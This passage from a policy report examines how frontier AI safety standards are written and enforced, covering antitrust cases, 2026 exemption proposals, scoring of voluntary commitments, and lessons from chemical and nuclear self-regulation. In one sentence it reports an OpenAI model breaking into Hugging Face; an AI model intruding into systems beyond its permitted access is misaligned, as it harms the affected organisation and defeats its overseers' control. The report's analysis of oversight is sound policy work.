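Waiving the membership fee would cut the cost of the part-time seat by only 5% and the full-time one by about 1%. Making the standards free would save even less. The main cost is staff time over several years. EN 18286 took almost 41 months from the Commission's request to its citation, so following its development for one day a week would have cost about €64,000.

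Much of the work starts in SC 42, which holds its own meetings, often outside Europe. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that joining both committees would require an organisation to double its resources.

Paying for outsiders to attend doesn't give them the necessary knowledge either, because most experts on frontier models work for the companies. A charity could pay a virologist to attend every meeting, but she might still be unable to judge an engineer's claim that a proposed test wouldn't work.

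### Two cases of abuse

Companies can also use a standard to harm a competitor, and two cases that reached the US Supreme Court show how.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers. In 1971 a small company, Hydrolevel, was selling a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. Its main competitor, McDonnell & Miller, had a vice president on the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped write a letter asking ASME about fuel cutoffs with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the answer. The answer suggested that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

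In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable even though ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court reasoned that the volunteers had appeared to act with ASME's authority and that ASME was best placed to prevent the abuse.

The same thing could happen with a frontier AI standard. A start-up might ask whether its cheaper method of testing for biological risks satisfies the INCITS framework, and an engineer from a competitor might draft the reply. A standards developer can reduce this danger by barring people with a commercial stake from answering such questions, having several people review each answer, and publishing the answers so that others can object.

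The second case was about a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on whether to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires in more kinds of building. An expert panel had backed the proposal. Companies that made steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied Tube, the largest of these companies, supplied 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

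Indian Head, which made plastic tubing, sued Allied Tube. Allied Tube replied that antitrust law doesn't punish companies for lobbying governments, and that influencing a code that governments routinely adopt was similar. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). It held that a company with an economic interest is not immune from antitrust liability when it takes part in a private association's decision and the resulting standard harms a competitor in the market. The Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition, but only if they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and the procedures guard against bias.

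ANSI's limits on each interest group might not have stopped Allied Tube. If all 230 recruits voted, they cast 29% of the votes, which is less than the one-third limit for safety standards. Without them, 70% of the votes would have been in favour of Indian Head's proposal. Other steel supporters may have pushed the industry's share above a third, but someone would have had to identify them. ANSI's separate ban on dominance fits the case better. Under that ban, Indian Head could have alleged in writing that the steel companies had used their numbers to prevent fair consideration of its proposal.

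### What AI developers may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. But courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means companies can't defend them by showing good reasons for them.

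| What developers might agree to do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a test method that each of them can ignore | Low | Each still decides alone what to release |
| Warn one another about jailbreaks | Low if they leave out prices and release plans | The warnings can improve every company's product |
| Sign separate contracts with one auditor who can order pauses | Moderate | One company's failed test could hold back another company's model |
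| Stop development together | High | A court could treat it as a limit on output |
| Have cloud providers refuse customers that don't meet the developers' standard | High | It could amount to a boycott |

The table shows why the Frontier Model Forum can publish guidance with fairly little legal risk but would face much more if it made members delay their models. Felstead points out that commitments, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to work but also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

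Safety may not be a defence under competition law. An engineers' association banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to warn it that it could face years of litigation and triple damages.

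Even a standard with no agreed delay could shut out competitors. For example, it might require developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. Companies that sell access to their models could comply, but open-weight developers couldn't, because they let anyone download their models and can't recall the copies. The requirement has a real safety purpose, so a court would probably weigh it under the rule of reason. A committee could lower the legal risk by stating the result it wants, such as that users can't get substantial help with a biological weapon. An open-weight developer could then try to meet the standard by removing dangerous material from the training data.

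#### Protection for standards developers

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires American courts to apply the rule of reason to a standards developer's work on standards. A developer that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC also owes only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if it loses an antitrust suit.

The Act sets much the same conditions as OMB's Circular A-119, so INCITS probably qualifies and the Forum probably doesn't. The new Authority would have to adopt open procedures and an appeals process to qualify. The Act protects only the organisation, so a company that packed a committee could still owe triple damages.

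The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors create a similar incentive. They say agreements on standards normally don't restrict competition if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and access to the standard is on fair terms.

### The push for an exemption in 2026

AI companies have complained for years that the law is unclear. According to Just Security, in-house lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact people at other companies about security problems. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share.

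Part of the problem is that the Biden administration, at the very end of its term, withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the Justice Department and the FTC had published in 2000. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains that the two agencies asked the public on 23 February 2026 whether to replace them. The Mercatus Center asked that new guidance cover standards and the coordination of safety tests, and CEI, a free-market advocacy group, wanted guidance specifically on AI safety and security.

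The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which two senators introduced in July, would go further. One of its two exemptions would let companies share information and assistance on serious AI risks, including weapons and loss of control. Google supported the bill partly because it would help companies work together on standards and benchmarks, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

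The second exemption would let companies agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI. They would have to notify the Justice Department first, but the bill sets no waiting period and doesn't require approval. The notices would be secret, so a start-up might not learn that its competitors had made an agreement that affected it.

Companies that relied on either exemption would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The bill excludes price-fixing and boycotts from the first exemption but has no such clause for the second. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), also required notice to the FTC and let the agency ask a court to stop an agreement.

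#### The slowdown lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to cooperate on slowing development and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover some safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI responded favourably in public the same day, though Sam Altman of OpenAI said the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work.

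Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers argue a slowdown would give paying customers less for their money. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements. Those statements may not be enough, because the plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement, and four executives can support the same idea without making one.

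The request for a waiver got little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration called the companies' campaign "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

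In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of its panel of antitrust experts, most respondents opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently plans to challenge a proposal. A letter could help a new standards body get started, although it wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

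### The case for having companies on the committee

Companies know things that the committees need. An engineer who has run a trial with novices can explain why a test gave a misleading result. Without such engineers, a committee might require a test that no one can carry out. The European Commission made a similar point to Corporate Europe Observatory, calling industry's majority a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

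A committee can learn what an AI company's employees know without giving the company a vote, as the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice did. The employees' knowledge is also more useful for measuring a model's abilities than for deciding how much risk the public should accept.

Outsiders can challenge the companies through public comment if they have time to read the drafts. The EU also pays four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving drafts in the working groups. But their funding is often too small, and they can't vote on the final text.

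Giving such groups a vote would help, and so would paying for their time as well as their travel. At the rate in the earlier estimate, ten full-time seats would cost about €750,000 a year, less than a third of the Forum's 2025 revenue. Someone other than the developers would have to provide the money.

Two other changes would take little effort. Committees could require consultants to name the clients who pay for their standards work, and chairs could treat colleagues from one company as a single voice when judging consensus. A company could still write the first draft, but other members would know which company was behind it.

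Universities could fill some of the empty seats. Lund supports membership of the Swedish AI committee, and any of its employees can get involved. White and Larsson think academics should take part much more, and point to precedents for giving them credit for work with science-policy organisations. Without that credit, a young researcher who spends a day a week on a draft standard has less time for the publications she needs to get her next job.

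## Whether standards written by firms change what firms do

AI companies have had few formal standards to follow so far, so most of the evidence on whether standards change what they do comes from less formal promises. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

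Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on their commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI and ethics. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had asked outsiders to attack its models, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

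The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with more than 60%. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues gave points only for measures a company had described in public, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its models. High scores can mislead too, because many of the 14 companies that got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound did so because they didn't make any.

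The commitments also don't explain how test results should affect a model's release, as Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still get full marks for testing.

### Why the Forum's members scored higher

The Forum may have improved its members' conduct, but the scores would probably be much the same if it hadn't. It admits only firms that already have safety practices. All six members signed the commitments in the first round, five days before the Forum was formed, so they had longer than most other signatories to publish evidence. Amazon and Meta had belonged to the Forum for only seven months when the scoring period ended.

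Inflection, the only first-round company outside the Forum, scored 37%. Its low score may reflect the loss of most of its staff, whom Microsoft had hired in March 2024, rather than its absence from the Forum. Membership also earned a point directly, because one of the 30 questions was whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks. That single point explains little of the gap between Inflection and the Forum's members.

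The larger problem is that nobody scored the companies before they made their promises. OpenAI had already brought in outside experts to attack GPT-4 before it signed, so it may have earned its point for outside testing without changing anything. A better test would score Amazon and Meta before and after they joined the Forum, and compare them with similar companies that stayed out.

### When a framework gets in the way

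Frontier safety frameworks have a similar record. The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework by February 2025. In April 2025, the Forum counted only 12 developers with a framework, so at least four signatories were apparently late.

Researchers have since graded the frameworks in detail, but mostly on what they contain. It's harder to find out whether a company follows its framework, because most of the work happens in private. Outsiders can at least see when a company publishes its safety reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

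Companies have sometimes followed their frameworks to their own disadvantage. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, although it hadn't established that the model had reached the company's biological threshold. OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra in 2026 for a similar reason.

But companies have also loosened their rules. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A month later, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Both companies loosened their rules again in 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and OpenAI rewrote its framework.

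A company may revise its own rule in good faith because the first version was unworkable. But a rule constrains a company little if the company can change it as soon as following it becomes expensive. A shared standard would constrain it more if changing the standard required other people's agreement.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has a much longer record. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of the American public had a favourable opinion of the industry, half the share in 1980. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

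Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could satisfy by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress. When *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution, the association had expelled nobody for poor work.

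American law required factories above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not their owners belonged to the association. King and Lenox could therefore compare members with non-members, using figures from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

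The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members of the programme improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the analyses they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen", because it makes good and bad companies look alike and takes pressure off the bad ones.

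The finding of slower improvement is less certain than the finding of no benefit. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time. But that method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to try to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from the effect of being the kind of firm that joins. An earlier draft illustrates their method with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company because it already has to do some of the required work. Once Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana belongs to a member too. The pressure in New Jersey should have no other effect on pollution in Louisiana, so any change there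 probably comes from membership.

Using this method and a second one based on firms' earlier membership of the association, they estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase cancelled out about three and a half years of cuts.

The method could make Responsible Care look better or worse than it was. The programme would look better if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its operations in Louisiana. It would look worse if Dow moved its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana, because the method would wrongly attribute the added pollution to the programme.

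Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. One estimate for the same years is that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A comparison of matched plants found a reduction about a fifth as large. A plausible reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If the same is true of AI, developers will follow shared guidance most closely when a failure would hurt them directly. They would then follow guidance on preventing model theft, which costs the developer a lot of money, more closely than guidance on preventing an epidemic, most of whose victims would have no connection with the company.

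#### Adding outside auditors

Critics of Responsible Care often blamed its lack of outside checks. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member had to get a certificate from an outside auditor.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change to third-party certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and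 found no significant effect on accidents.

Certification may still have had some effect, since serious accidents are so rare that the benefit of even a useful programme might not be detectable. But these results should worry anyone who expects certificates to make up for a weak standard. The auditors were certifying a management system, and a factory can have a good system and high emissions. In Gujarat, where reformers also changed who chose and paid the auditors, pollution did fall.

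The American Chemistry Council still reports its progress without a comparison group, so its figures don't show what members would have done without the programme. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) records a 45% fall in members' sulphur oxide emissions since 2017 and a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants, a rise the council attributes partly to more facilities reporting these pollutants.

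### What a management certificate changes

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have existed only since 2024, but researchers have studied older management system standards for years. Their main difficulty is that well-run companies are more likely to seek a certificate, so in a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies, the effects of existing good management look like effects of the standard.

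*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, at more than 3,000 American facilities. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others, even after the study controlled for past pollution, past legal violations and the facilities' reasons for joining. This result is more encouraging than those from Responsible Care, and it suggests that a standard with no fixed limits can still change what some companies do.

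*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. In a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, those that adopted the standard were more likely to survive and grew faster than similar companies that didn't. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not, so the standard may have prevented mostly minor injuries. Matching can't rule out that managers sought the certificate because they already expected to grow.

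A missing test report or an unclear line of responsibility might be a frontier developer's equivalent of a minor injury. ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly reduce such problems, but neither study tested whether certification stops managers from accepting a large risk.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

Supporters of self-regulation usually prefer the example of American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the country's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities fund INPO, and its board consists of their chief executives.

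INPO sends inspectors, including experienced staff from other utilities, to each plant. Taylor and Wolak (2012) explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that the inspectors examine the workers' knowledge, the equipment's condition, the plant's procedures and the quality of its management. INPO then briefs the company's chief executive in person, in front of the managers responsible.

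Once a year, INPO shows the chief executives, in a private meeting, how every company scored on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). One executive called this "management by embarrassment". Executives who had spent their careers trying to reach the top hated to see their names among the lowest scores.

INPO at first sent each plant's evaluation to the whole industry, but it softened its criticism because chief executives worried about who else would read it. INPO now gives the full report only to the plant's owner. Its former head James Ellis says this change made discussions franker. It also prevents the public from checking INPO's work.

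Insurance rates also help hold companies to account, according to *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015). Devanney, a fierce critic of the government regulator, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also requires all reactor owners to help pay for a major accident at any one reactor.

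The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice sent the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

#### The trouble at Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known success was at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. Its inspectors found managers unwilling to enforce standards, and a year later little had changed. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive and met him privately, but the next inspection still found many problems. INPO then set up an industry panel, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. The new managers carried out the reforms, and the plant became safer and more reliable.

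Taylor and Wolak describe this as an example of INPO enforcing its advice without legal power. But the NRC had ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987, after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. Philadelphia Electric's board had to satisfy INPO while its reactors were earning nothing, so it's hard to know whether INPO's criticism would have been enough by itself.

#### How much credit INPO deserves

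American reactors ran at less than half their capacity in the early 1970s and at about 91% in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them, and no American reactor has since had an accident as serious.

But INPO was only one of several changes. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell describe how the NRC stepped up its own inspections after the accident and later kept several plants closed for years. Small operators also merged into larger ones, and regulators and electricity markets began to reward owners for keeping their reactors running.

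Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The record is consistent with INPO working well, but nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gives the utilities "the bulk of the credit".

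### How closely frontier AI resembles nuclear power

Several conditions that supported INPO were weak or missing in Responsible Care before 2005.

| Condition | American nuclear power | Responsible Care before 2005 | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's accident hurts the others | Strongly, through closures and shared liability | Partly, through the industry's reputation | Partly, but competitors could also gain customers |
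| Outsiders to the firm inspect it | INPO and the NRC both do | Members assessed themselves | Some developers let outsiders test their models, on terms they negotiate |
| Poor work has a penalty | Low ratings, costlier insurance, pressure on managers | The association could expel members but never had | The Forum has published no penalties |
| A regulator can step in | The NRC can close a plant | Regulators enforced pollution laws, not the codes | The EU can impose fines; no US agency has general power over releases |
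| Firms compete little and have few secrets | Mostly true | Mostly false | False |

With only two industries and five differences between them, nobody can tell which difference mattered most. Andrew King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from governments or campaigners and on impartial checks of whether members comply. The studies of Responsible Care's auditors suggest that checks alone may not be enough.

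#### Whether one accident would hurt every developer

After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, several European countries decided to give up nuclear power, including some whose own plants had not failed. They could do so because they had other ways to make electricity. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks lack the incentive nuclear operators have to watch one another, since governments consider finance too important to shut down.

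AI is probably closer to banking. Many businesses already depend on it, and American officials worry about falling behind China, so one company's accident seems unlikely to lead to a ban on all frontier models. A smaller accident might even bring the other developers new customers. But they also face some of the political consequences. A few months after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, six companies had to sign the White House accord.

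Congress could strengthen the incentive with a law like the Price-Anderson Act. If every large developer had to pay part of the damages when another developer caused a catastrophe, Google would have a financial reason to ask how OpenAI tested its models, and OpenAI would find it harder to refuse to answer. The law would have to define which accidents count, and the companies' combined money might still not cover the damages.

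#### Who would do the inspecting

Ellis doubts that other industries can easily copy INPO. Utilities traditionally served different regions, used nearly identical technology and had no secrets to protect, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without learning anything that would help her employer compete. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI could learn a lot about its next model. Frontier AI would therefore need inspectors who don't work for a competitor, and those are scarce.

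The private ranking would be much easier to copy. There are so few frontier developers that their chief executives could meet in one room and view the ranking together. The Forum's board consists largely of policy staff, who may have little power to delay a release. But embarrassment only influences executives who care about the ranking. Nuclear executives gained little by cutting corners because regulators limited what their companies could earn, whereas an AI executive whose company ranks last on safety may release a new model before competitors do.

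#### The regulator behind the scheme

The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill asked whether the offshore drilling industry could create a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) "as a supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO can hold companies to a higher standard than the law requires because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces the minimum. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) also operates under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

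The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would lack the government backing that both King and INPO's history suggest such a body needs. The EU could provide some of that backing. The authority would be much harder to ignore if it reported its worst findings to the European Commission, which can fine developers, but its members would have to agree to this in advance.

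#### Finding out whether it works

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required non-members to report the same figures as members. Frontier AI has no equivalent record. The incident reports that California and the EU now require could start one, if regulators published enough detail and companies counted incidents in the same way.

Even then, a comparison between six members of the Forum and a handful of other developers would have little statistical power. Researchers could learn more by tracking particular practices. For example, they could record which developers ran trials with novices before and after the Forum recommended them, and whether those trials ever delayed a release. The companies have not yet published most of that information, but the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could collect it.
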